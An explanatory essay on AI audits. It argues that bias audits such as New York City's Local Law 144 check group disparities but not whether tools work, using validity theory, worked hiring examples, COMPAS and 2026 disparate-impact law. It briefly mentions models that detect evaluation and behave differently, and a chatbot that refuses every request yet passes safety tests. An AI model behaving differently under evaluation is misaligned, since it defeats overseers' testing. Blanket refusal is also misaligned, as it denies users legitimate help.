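# AI audits that test for harm but not for whether the system works

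## What a harm audit checks and what a performance test checks

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system against a stated expectation, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. Regulators, buyers and researchers audit software that screens job applicants, directs police patrols, reads medical scans or answers questions from the public. Many of these audits check for one kind of harm, such as unequal treatment of men and women, but do not test whether the system does what its seller promised. Researchers have criticized this gap since at least 2022.

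New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. *The Rules of the City of New York* give the example of a résumé-screening tool that selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The auditor calculates selection rates of 48 and 47 percent, then divides the women's rate by the men's to get an impact ratio of 0.979. The auditor does the same for race and for combinations of race and sex, and that is nearly everything the city requires. None of these figures depends on how the 1,222 selected people later did at work, so the results could be identical even if the tool had picked the worst candidates.

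A second example in the rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor compares how often men and women score above the median. Nobody has to define culture fit or show whether people who have it make better employees. Yet the city's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lists an assessment of a candidate's "fit for the job or likelihood of success" among the predictions that bring a tool under the law.

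### Terms

The New York exercise is a harm audit, which checks a system's outputs for a defined kind of harm. Here the harm is a disparity between groups; for a chatbot it might be dangerous content. The city's statute, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, calls this a "bias audit" and requires it to test at least for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

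A performance test checks whether a system does its stated job by comparing its results with an independent measure of that job. The stated job is the task and setting for which a vendor sells the system or an organisation deploys it. For the résumé screener, a tester might compare the tool's scores with supervisors' ratings of the same people a year later. Only people who were hired have such ratings, which is one reason this is harder than counting selections. The measure has to be independent because a tool trained on interviewers' past decisions will naturally agree with those interviewers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that several indicators may agree only because they share a bias or a convention of measurement.

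Validity is the degree to which a score measures or predicts what its seller says it does. A tool is valid only for a particular use, so a typing test may be valid for hiring typists but worthless for hiring managers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges of other models' output, lists six components of validity, beginning with whether the results look plausible. Of these, predictive validity matters most for oversight. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains it as whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment.

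Reliability is the consistency of a score when nothing relevant has changed. A tool that ranked applicants by the length of their surnames would be reliable, because it would return the same ranking every time, but it would be useless. Validity requires reliability, because an erratic score cannot predict much. But *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, points out that a measure can be reliable and still not valid.

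### Three levels of "it works"

People who say that a system works may mean quite different things. Take a tool that reads scans for signs of disease.

At level one, the tool is accurate on cases whose answers are already known, such as stored scans that specialists have labelled. Accuracy is how often its outputs match those answers. Medical testers usually split it into sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the tool catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly passes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites a 2016 evaluation in which an image-reading system scored high on both against ophthalmologists' judgments. This is better evidence than most vendors of hiring tools can show, because there is a clinical account of what the images and labels mean, but it covers only stored images.

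At level two, the tool is accurate in the hospital that uses it, with that hospital's scanners, patients and staff. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that most testing before release takes place in controlled environments, and that models do not always perform in real use as those tests led people to expect. They add a newer difficulty, which is that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and so may behave differently afterwards.

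At level three, the tool improves the outcome its buyer wanted to improve. A tool's effect is the change in real outcomes, such as crimes or deaths, that results from using it. A tool that reads scans could be right about every patient and still have no effect if it flags only tumours the radiologist had already seen. To detect an effect, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the tool, usually with a comparison group. Even then, the outcome measure can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise people's scores through fluent or wordy output without any gain in the skill the researchers set out to measure.

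Each level requires new evidence: labelled cases for the first, outcomes from the live setting for the second, and a comparison for the third. A system can do poorly at one level and well at a later one, though. For example, a crude alarm with mediocre accuracy might still save lives if it gets nurses to check on patients more often.

### Four settings

The division between harm audits and performance tests differs across hiring, policing, medicine and general-purpose models. In New York, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the audit rule for hiring. Auditors must report selection or scoring rates by sex and race, but no figures on job performance are required. The audit law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although anti-discrimination law still applies.

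Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. No US agency approves it before a police force buys it. The people who have scrutinized it are largely journalists, activists and academics, and they have focused on skewed data, racial disparity and secrecy. A police force can use the forecasts for years without finding out whether they reduce crime.

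The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical AI devices in the United States. Most of these devices reach the market through clearance, which lets a maker sell a device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA does look at performance, most often as accuracy on known cases, but a maker does not generally have to show that patients fare better.

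General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have no single overseer and no single stated purpose. Developers, government institutes and outside specialists red-team them, which means deliberately trying to make them produce harmful outputs or behave dangerously to find weaknesses. Developers also publish many capability scores. But when a firm builds a tutoring service or a benefits adviser on such a model, the model's scores don't measure how well that product works.

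### The functionality assumption

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the complaint that policy overlooks whether AI systems work. It describes a "functionality assumption", an unspoken premise that deployed AI systems work, and finds it among AI's critics as well as its promoters. The paper cites a review of AI ethics guidelines, few of which acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised. It also points to a method from fairness research that removes disparate impact from a model while preserving rank, which is useful only if the original ranking was right. Similarly, an explanation that tells a rejected applicant how to do better next time is useful only if the model was measuring something real. According to the paper, audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats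 an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product.

To show that the assumption fails, they used a repository of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had compiled. From more than 800 entries they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They tagged these by cause and merged the tags into four types of failure, which they illustrated with well-known cases.

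The first family is impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". A harm auditor could have tested the claim about bias, but the software could not have worked either way, because a face holds no information about criminality. Raji and colleagues also put many predictive policing tools in this family, arguing that accurate data about when and where crimes occur "does not and will never exist". Gaps in crime records are a serious problem, but the case for including these tools is weaker, because a forecast of reported burglaries can at least be tested against burglaries reported later.

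Engineering failures come from bad design or construction. In 2011, Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had to throw out two-thirds of their historical records because of entry errors and nonsensical data, but they still used the rest. The state treated the formula as a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure.

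Post-deployment failures appear only once people use a system. The Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which greatly raised the chance of a false match. A vendor's accuracy figures on good photographs would not have shown this risk.

Communication failures are false or inflated claims. The start-up ScaleFactor told investors and small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

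Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases because something had gone wrong, so the number of cases does not measure how often AI systems fail. A repository that journalists compile will also favour failures that make news. The researchers looked for faults in the technology itself and set aside failures in the institutions around it. Their taxonomy has no obvious place for a system that is accurate in use but improves nothing, so it is most useful for the first two levels of "it works" and offers little on the third.

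Raji and colleagues acknowledge that functionality is hard to define. Fitness for the intended use is not quite adequate as a definition, because some intended uses are impossible. Nor is matching the vendor's claims, because the vendor may have chosen specifications too weak to solve the problem. Meeting stakeholders' expectations is too broad, since those include ethical concerns as well as performance. If applicants expect a hiring tool to be fair, an unfair tool does not work under that definition, which makes it hard to separate a performance test from a harm audit. Raji and colleagues catalogued failures instead of relying on a definition. Another option is to tie a performance test to the tool's stated job, though this gives a tester little to go on when the job is as vague as "culture fit".

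They exempt the FDA from their criticism of regulators, since its guidance on AI in medical software strongly emphasizes performance. They partly exempt the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which included controls on safety and performance before marketing, though they note that its main concerns lay elsewhere. They also argue that consumer-protection and product-liability law already covers products that do not work.

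Progress since 2022 has made two of the paper's remarks out of date. The paper called worries about losing control of autonomous systems extremely premature, and complained that discussion of large language models dismissed how little those models could do in practice. Its argument about oversight does not depend on either remark. A very capable model can still be sold for a job on which nobody has tested it, and models that can tell when they are being tested make it harder to learn from testing.

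### Performance in the typologies of audits

Later writers on auditing have treated performance separately, usually as one item in a list. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare AI with American cars. One agency enforces safety standards, another checks the fuel economy makers must disclose, and outside auditors verify the other claims makers use to win customers. A car that meets every safety standard can still burn far more fuel than its maker advertised.

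*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Raji co-wrote, defines audits broadly enough to cover performance as well as fairness. But the process it describes starts with "harms discovery", in which auditors work out whom a system might affect and what harm or measurement to look for. An auditor who starts there is likely to notice poor performance mainly when it has already hurt someone.

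*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) sorts audits into ethical, legal and technical kinds, with accuracy and reliability in the technical group, and stresses that one audit can combine all three. It also repeats the observation that feeding inputs to a system and studying the outputs is a good way to look for unlawful discrimination, and that an outsider can do it without the developer's cooperation. This may help explain why harm audits are so common. A performance test often needs outcomes, such as job ratings or patient records, that only the employer or the hospital holds.

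The 2026 lists are longer. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) uses five types of audit: compliance, ethics-based, empirical, technical and data. Technical audits check that a system is "working as intended". Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) turns these into types of audit: functional, operational, human-AI interaction, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale impact. Both define the functional category as a check that the system *continues* to work as intended, which assumes that somebody established at the start that it worked. Raji and colleagues objected to that assumption.

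*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, shows a similar pattern in commercial practice. Reliability is one of its ten top-level categories, but the example it follows from definition to grade is a harm, the leaking of personal data. It cites published benchmark results in which GPT-4-0314, an old OpenAI model, disclosed email addresses in none of the trials when it had seen no example of disclosure, in 51 percent after one example and in 84 percent after three. The model receives the lowest grade, E, and that grade does not depend on how well it performs a customer's task.

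*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. These audits assessed technical performance more often than any other quality, at 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for lack of bias and 31 percent for fairness, so it would be wrong to say that auditors generally ignore performance. However, the sample leans towards medicine, which accounts for about a third of it, compared with an eighth for hiring, and nearly two-thirds of the documents propose or conceptualise an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The review also found that many of the documents treat a model's accuracy as if it were the performance of the whole system. One audit of melanoma classifiers claimed to examine AI systems but measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity.

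## What a harm score reveals about performance

A harm audit might reveal something about performance even if it isn't designed to. If broken tools tended to treat groups unequally, passing a bias audit would be some evidence that a tool works. Whether passing is evidence depends on the auditor's measure and the kind of harm, and a few made-up numbers are enough to work this out.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

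As a formula, the calculation that New York requires is:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of New York's bias audits, gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, exactly the minimum under the four-fifths rule, so the employer passes. New York sets no threshold of its own.

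The rule comes from employee selection guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted jointly with other agencies. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and in October Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review.

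Suppose that 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for 200 jobs, and that 100 people in each group would do the job well. An employer tries three tools, each of which selects 100 people from each group. One tool scores applicants at random. A fifth of the applicants are good, so about a fifth of its picks are too, or 40 out of 200. A middling tool finds 50 good workers in each group, and a perfect tool finds all 200. Under every tool the selection rate is 0.20 for both groups, so the impact ratio is 1.0 every time. An employer who read only the audit could not tell which of the three it had bought. (One published New York audit did in fact use random scores.)

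If a random scorer picked 200 names from the whole pool, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about 7 percent of the time. With 50 applicants per group and 20 jobs, that would happen about 45 percent of the time, which is why the exception for small numbers matters.

Now let group B contain 70 good workers instead of 100. A perfect tool selects every good worker and no one else, so it takes 100 people from A and 70 from B. Its selection rates are 0.20 and 0.14, so the impact ratio is 0.14/0.20 = 0.7 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. A random scorer filling the same 170 jobs takes about 85 people from each group and passes, although only about 29 of the 170 are good workers.

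| Tool | Good workers selected (100 in each group) | Impact ratio | Good workers selected (100 in A, 70 in B) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 40 of 200 | 1.0 | about 29 of 170 | about 1.0 |
| Middling | 100 of 200 | 1.0 | 85 of 170 | 0.7 |
| Perfect | 200 of 200 | 1.0 | 170 of 170 | 0.7 |

The employer could make the perfect tool comply with the rule by taking 94 people from A and 76 from B. It would lose only six of the 170 good workers. But it would be choosing people partly by their group, and the Justice Department complains that the guidelines pressure employers to discriminate in this way.

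An employer whose selection procedure fails the rule can still defend it under the guidelines by validating it, which means showing that it relates to job performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. But under the guidelines, agencies will not usually expect validation when the overall selection process shows no adverse impact. The employer with the perfect tool would therefore have to produce a validity study that the employer with the random scorer would not need.

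### Who counts as a good worker

In the example so far, group B really had only 70 good workers. Suppose instead that both groups contain 100 good workers, but supervisors give good ratings to only 70 of those in B. A tool that predicts the ratings perfectly will select 100 people from A and 70 from B, and its impact ratio will again be 0.7. This time the flag is justified, because the tool is turning away 30 good workers whom supervisors would underrate. The audit figures are identical in the two cases, and a performance test against the supervisors' ratings would not distinguish them either, since the tool predicts those ratings perfectly both times.

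In measurement theory terms, the ratings lack construct validity. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as job performance. People measure it through an observable stand-in, such as sales or ratings, and construct validity is the degree to which those measurements capture the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms discussed in work on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in.

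One example is a type of model that US healthcare organisations use to choose patients for extra care. The models predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that the patients who cost the most need the most care. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs. Only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black, a lower share than racial gaps in health would suggest. A test of how well the model predicted costs would not have exposed the fault. Researchers found it by looking at the disparity and then comparing predicted costs with patients' health. This is a good argument for using harm audits as a source of evidence about performance, since an odd disparity can lead an investigator to a bad measure. The disparity alone did not prove the fault, though, so the researchers also needed data on patients'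 health.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and several of them apply directly to the hiring tool. Content validity is how fully a measure covers the construct. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, point out that a single performance figure, such as sales, can leave out politeness to customers and help to coworkers. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, though two crime-risk scores will tend to agree if both treat arrests as crimes. A score lacks discriminant validity when it reflects something it shouldn't, as the cost predictions reflected access to care. For predictive validity, a score has to predict an outcome that nobody built into the model, so the usual machine-learning test on held-back data isn't enough.

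The seventh aspect is the consequences of using a measure, including its effects on society. If consequences belong to validity, a full validity study already contains a harm audit, and nobody can fully separate the two checks. Disciplines differ in what they choose to include in "validity". The EEOC's guidelines accept three kinds of validity study and define all three by their connection to job performance.

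Measurement theory also explains why the random scorer passes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* links systematic errors to problems of validity and random errors to problems of reliability. Random errors mostly cancel out when an auditor averages over a large group, so they barely affect an impact ratio, however many bad hires they cause. A simple reliability check would catch them, because if the employer used the random scorer twice on the same applicants, the two rankings would be unrelated. Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case of this kind, in which a model for rating teachers gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

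*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns ideas like these into questions for an organisation to discuss when deciding whether to build a predictive tool at all. It is sensible to ask them then, because if the tool would predict a bad stand-in for the outcome that matters, improving the algorithm won't fix the problem.

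### Audits that compare error rates

Some harm audits compare how often a tool is wrong about each group. The best-known example is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. As Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Here, the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated high risk.

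Reporters could not have calculated COMPAS's error rates without ground truth, a record of what each person did. An error-rate audit that has this record for everyone the tool assessed also produces performance data, because the same table of predictions and outcomes gives the tool's overall accuracy and its sensitivity, or true positive rate. The record may still be a poor measure of what people did. COMPAS's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests.

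The error rates from a harm audit reveal whether a tool works only if someone looks at their levels as well as the gap between groups. Hiring by coin flip selects, on average, half of the good workers and half of the others in each group. The error rates are equal across groups, so an audit of the gap alone would find nothing wrong. The levels reveal the problem, because a tool whose true positive rate is no higher than its false positive rate is no better than chance at identifying good workers.

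A perfect tool also passes, even when group B has only 70 good workers, because it makes no errors. In that respect, comparing error rates is an improvement on the impact ratio. But an imperfect tool can still fail for reasons that have little to do with how well it was built. In the version with 70 good workers in B, the middling tool selects 100 people from A and 70 from B. In each group, half of its picks are good and it finds half of the good workers. Yet it wrongly selects 12.5 percent of the unsuitable applicants in A (50 of 400) and 8.1 percent of those in B (35 of 430). Wang and colleagues cite theorems showing that when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect tool whose scores mean the same thing for both groups cannot keep all its error rates equal.

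In hiring, the ground truth is usually incomplete. After a year, an employer that used the middling tool in the original example knows that 100 of its 200 recruits are good. It doesn't know that another 100 good candidates were among the 800 people it rejected, so it can't calculate either error rate. Wang and colleagues find the same gap at Upstart, a lending company that learns about defaults only from people who received loans, and at HireVue, which makes hiring assessments and trains its models on people the client has already hired. They report published AUC figures for HireVue of 0.68 to 0.81. AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. The figures are clearly better than chance, but results for a firm's existing staff may not hold for its applicants.

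### The value of a tool per person

Neither a false positive rate nor a gap between groups shows whether a tool is worth using. For a tool that flags people for some action, the average value per person assessed, compared with flagging nobody, is:

net value = p·TPR·b − (1−p)·FPR·c

Here p is the share of people assessed who have the condition or quality the tool is meant to detect. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate, b is the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and c is the loss from acting on a wrong one. The term before the minus sign is the benefit from correct flags, and the term after it is the loss from wrong ones.

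In the original hiring example, p is 0.2. The random scorer selects a fifth of the good workers and a fifth of the others, so its net value is 0.04b − 0.16c. This is better than hiring nobody only if the employer gains more than four times as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one. The middling tool has a net value of 0.1b − 0.1c, so it is better than hiring nobody if the employer gains more from a good hire than it loses from a bad one. The perfect tool has a net value of 0.2b.

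A system that never flags anyone has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero. It passes an audit for false alarms because it raises none, and an audit for unequal treatment because it treats all groups alike, but its net value is zero. A chatbot that refuses every request would similarly pass a test for dangerous answers.

In this formula, the value of a tool with fixed error rates also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. If a fifth of the people have the condition, its net value per person is 0.18b − 0.08c, where b is the benefit of a correct flag and c is the harm of a wrong one. If one in a hundred has it, the value falls to 0.009b − 0.099c, and the tool does more good than harm only if b is more than eleven times c.

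Putting numbers on b and c is difficult. Wang and colleagues say that for most applications there is no consensus on how to weigh false positives against false negatives. For pretrial detention, Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that c is very high. Even short periods of detention do such grave harm that no existing risk tool, including those with respectable accuracy, could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. Such surveys depend on how well people can imagine jail, but the usual alternative is to ignore c.

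The benefit b depends on what happens after the flag. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving to move to another city. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as when higher bail makes reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to give them less care would harm them, even though the pattern was accurate. *Against Predictive Optimization* argues that problems like these are inherent in using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) belongs to a newer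 line of work that tries to estimate the effect of the intervention instead.

### Three relations between harm and performance

Whether a harm audit can stand alone depends on what happens to the harm as the system gets better at its job.

Some harm comes from errors, and it falls as performance rises. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Raji and colleagues describe one of them, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. Auditing for this kind of harm already involves much of a performance test, because auditors can't count false accusations without finding out who committed fraud. If they counted only false accusations, a system that accused nobody would get the best possible score. They also need to know how far the errors can be reduced. Wang and colleagues cite research in which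 COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. A simple formula using two facts about a defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment, so even the best predictor would make mistakes about them.

Other systems do harm because they work. A face recognition system that a government uses to track protesters does more damage the better it works, and so does a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. An audit that finds this kind of harm doesn't need a separate test of performance, because a working set of instructions is dangerous whatever else the model can do. A result that shows no harm is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused to help or may have been unable to. If it was unable to, the result may not hold for a more capable version,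 so the auditor also needs to test what the model can do. Assuming that a system works can also lead critics to overstate its danger. Raji and colleagues mention Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose personality profiles supposedly swayed voters, although its product was barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

Other harms do not depend on performance at all. Narayanan suspects that many automated hiring tools are "elaborate random number generators", and argues that they would do harm even if they produced no group disparities, because they demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. A better tool would demean them just as much. Narayanan also asks readers to imagine COMPAS without any racial disparity. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime that has not happened, even if the forecast were more accurate. An audit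 can establish that harms like these exist without testing performance. That is enough to decide whether to use the system only if the harm rules it out whatever the benefits. Otherwise someone has to weigh the harm against what the system achieves, which requires a performance test. Raji and colleagues note that this weighing is quick when the product does not work, because there are no benefits to weigh against the harm.

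Group disparity, the harm that bias audits measure, has no fixed relation to performance. When both groups have 100 good workers, the two are unrelated. When group A has 100 and group B has 70, replacing a random scorer with a perfect tool lowers the impact ratio from 1.0 to 0.7, so disparity grows as the tool improves. When both groups have 100 but supervisors recognise only 70 of group B's, correcting the ratings would improve the tool and return the ratio to 1.0. An auditor needs an independent measure of who does the job well to tell which case applies to an employer.

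## What hiring, policing and general AI rules require

An employer that wants an independent measure of who does a job well has to pay for it and then wait, often for a year or more. Few will do this unless a law requires it, and most laws on automated hiring and policing don't. New York City's audit law doesn't require any test of whether a tool works. Under federal employment law, whether a tool works has mattered since 1971, but only after someone shows a disparity between groups, and the Trump administration has been dismantling even that rule since 2025. The European Union's AI Act and the White House's instructions to federal agencies require more, at least on paper.

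### New York City's Local Law 144

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before it uses the tool. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

The statute makes disparate impact only the minimum that a bias audit must cover, so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules, could also have required a performance test of what a tool's scores predict. It required only the rates, the impact ratios and some information about the data behind them.

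The rules mention accuracy only in defining which tools the law covers. Machine-learning software is covered if a computer chose at least some of its inputs or their weights "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". A vendor of such software has presumably measured its accuracy against some benchmark, perhaps recruiters' past decisions, but nobody has to publish the figure or say what the benchmark was.

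Of the law's requirements, the notice to candidates comes closest to addressing the tool's stated purpose, because it must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An employer could write "leadership" in the notice without any evidence that its software detects leadership or that the job requires it. It could comply with the whole law, which many employers apparently don't, without learning anything about whether its tool is valid.

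### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main federal ban on discrimination at work. Duke Power already required a high-school education for its better-paid jobs, and it added a general intelligence test on the day Title VII took effect in 1965. Both requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones. Employees who had got the same jobs earlier, without a diploma or a test, were doing them satisfactorily.

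In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job. The Court wrote that any test an employer uses "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". This is a clear demand for validity, but it applied only because the requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. If the rates had been the same, Duke Power could have kept the requirements even if they were unrelated to the job.

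Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII in 1991. A disparate-impact claim that gets as far as a trial now goes through three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
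3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity.

In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion at the second step with the applicant. The 1991 law moved it to the employer, which was sensible because only the employer has the job ratings.

Performance matters at the second and third steps, but an applicant who can't get past the first step never reaches them.

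### What counted as proof

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule, turned "job related" into a technical standard that an employer can meet with any of three kinds of validity study.

A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of work behavior. An employer might score this year's applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare them with supervisors' ratings a year later. A quicker version tests existing staff, whose ratings are already on file. The guidelines generally look for a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. In a very large sample, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant, so the guidelines also tell employers to consider how large the correlation is.

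A content study shows that a test reproduces an important part of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Under the guidelines, a content study alone is not enough for a procedure presented as measuring a trait such as personality, judgment or leadership. A vendor selling a "culture fit" score would therefore need one of the other two kinds of study.

A construct study has to show that the tool measures a characteristic and that the characteristic matters for success in the job. A study of a tool meant to measure culture fit would first have to define culture fit.

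The guidelines also rule out several substitutes for a study, including a product's name, its promotional literature, the number of firms that use it, and testimonials from its sellers. Client lists and case studies from the vendor of an AI hiring tool would not have counted.

Validating a test takes work. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also objected to the guidelines' statement that an employer needs no validity study where there is no adverse impact. It argued that an employer often can't know whether there is adverse impact until it does the calculations, and that virtually every practice has some adverse impact on some group. If so, the duty to validate applied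 more widely than its wording suggests. But agencies applying the four-fifths rule would generally not have pursued smaller gaps, so an employer with a small gap had little reason to find out whether its test worked.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on June 9 that they were not.

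The argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so. An employer that is liable for unequal results can protect itself by adjusting the results by race. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The lawyers conclude that, to avoid creating this pressure, the government may treat a disparity only as a clue to deliberate discrimination. An innocent explanation for the disparity is then enough to dispel the suspicion.

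At the second step of a disparate-impact claim, employers then need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. On this reading, the validation rules are unlawful because they require far more. The lawyers add that the rules are expensive to follow and discourage employers from trying new methods.

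The opinion's examples of presumptively job-related practices include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, which are very close to the requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The lawyers try to reconcile their view with *Griggs* by pointing to the serious risk of deliberate discrimination at Duke Power, which had rigidly segregated jobs by race. That is a fair point about the company, but the Court decided the case on the premise that nobody had proved intent.

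The opinion does not mention AI, but its presumption covers selection procedures in general, and a culture-fit score has at least a plausible connection to most jobs. An employer relying on the opinion could use such a score without checking whether it predicts anything.

The applicant would have to supply the evidence of performance. At the third step, the Office of Legal Counsel would require applicants to prove that an alternative has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking account of its cost. If the cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the claim would fail. A rejected applicant would therefore have to compare how well the employer's tool and another tool pick good workers, even though the employer may never have tested its own.

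The complaint about paperwork has some force, since 34 items of documentation is a lot for a small firm. *Ricci* also shows that employers face real pressure to discard results by race, but the case is a poor argument against validation. The Supreme Court found that New Haven's exam was job-related, which would have given the city a defense against a disparate-impact claim. Evidence that the exam worked should have let the city keep the results. A simpler standard of proof would deal with the paperwork without presuming that every test works.

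The opinion does not cover age discrimination, because age does not get the same constitutional protection as race. This could matter for software, because in May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age-discrimination claim over Workday's applicant-screening tools to go ahead as a nationwide collective action.

### The former officials' reply

On July 1, EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials that includes former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), the group argues that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination and since 1964 has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. The group also says the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, ignores how the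 majority reconciled the two parts of the statute, and offers no evidence that the established reading pushes employers into race-based decisions.

On job-relatedness, the statute's wording favors the former officials. Congress required employers to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and a presumption in the employer's favor largely reverses that requirement. It is harder to predict how the Supreme Court would rule. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Justice Department wants the same approach for Title VII. The former officials reply that *Callais* concerned intentional, race-based redistricting, which is very different from a hiring test.

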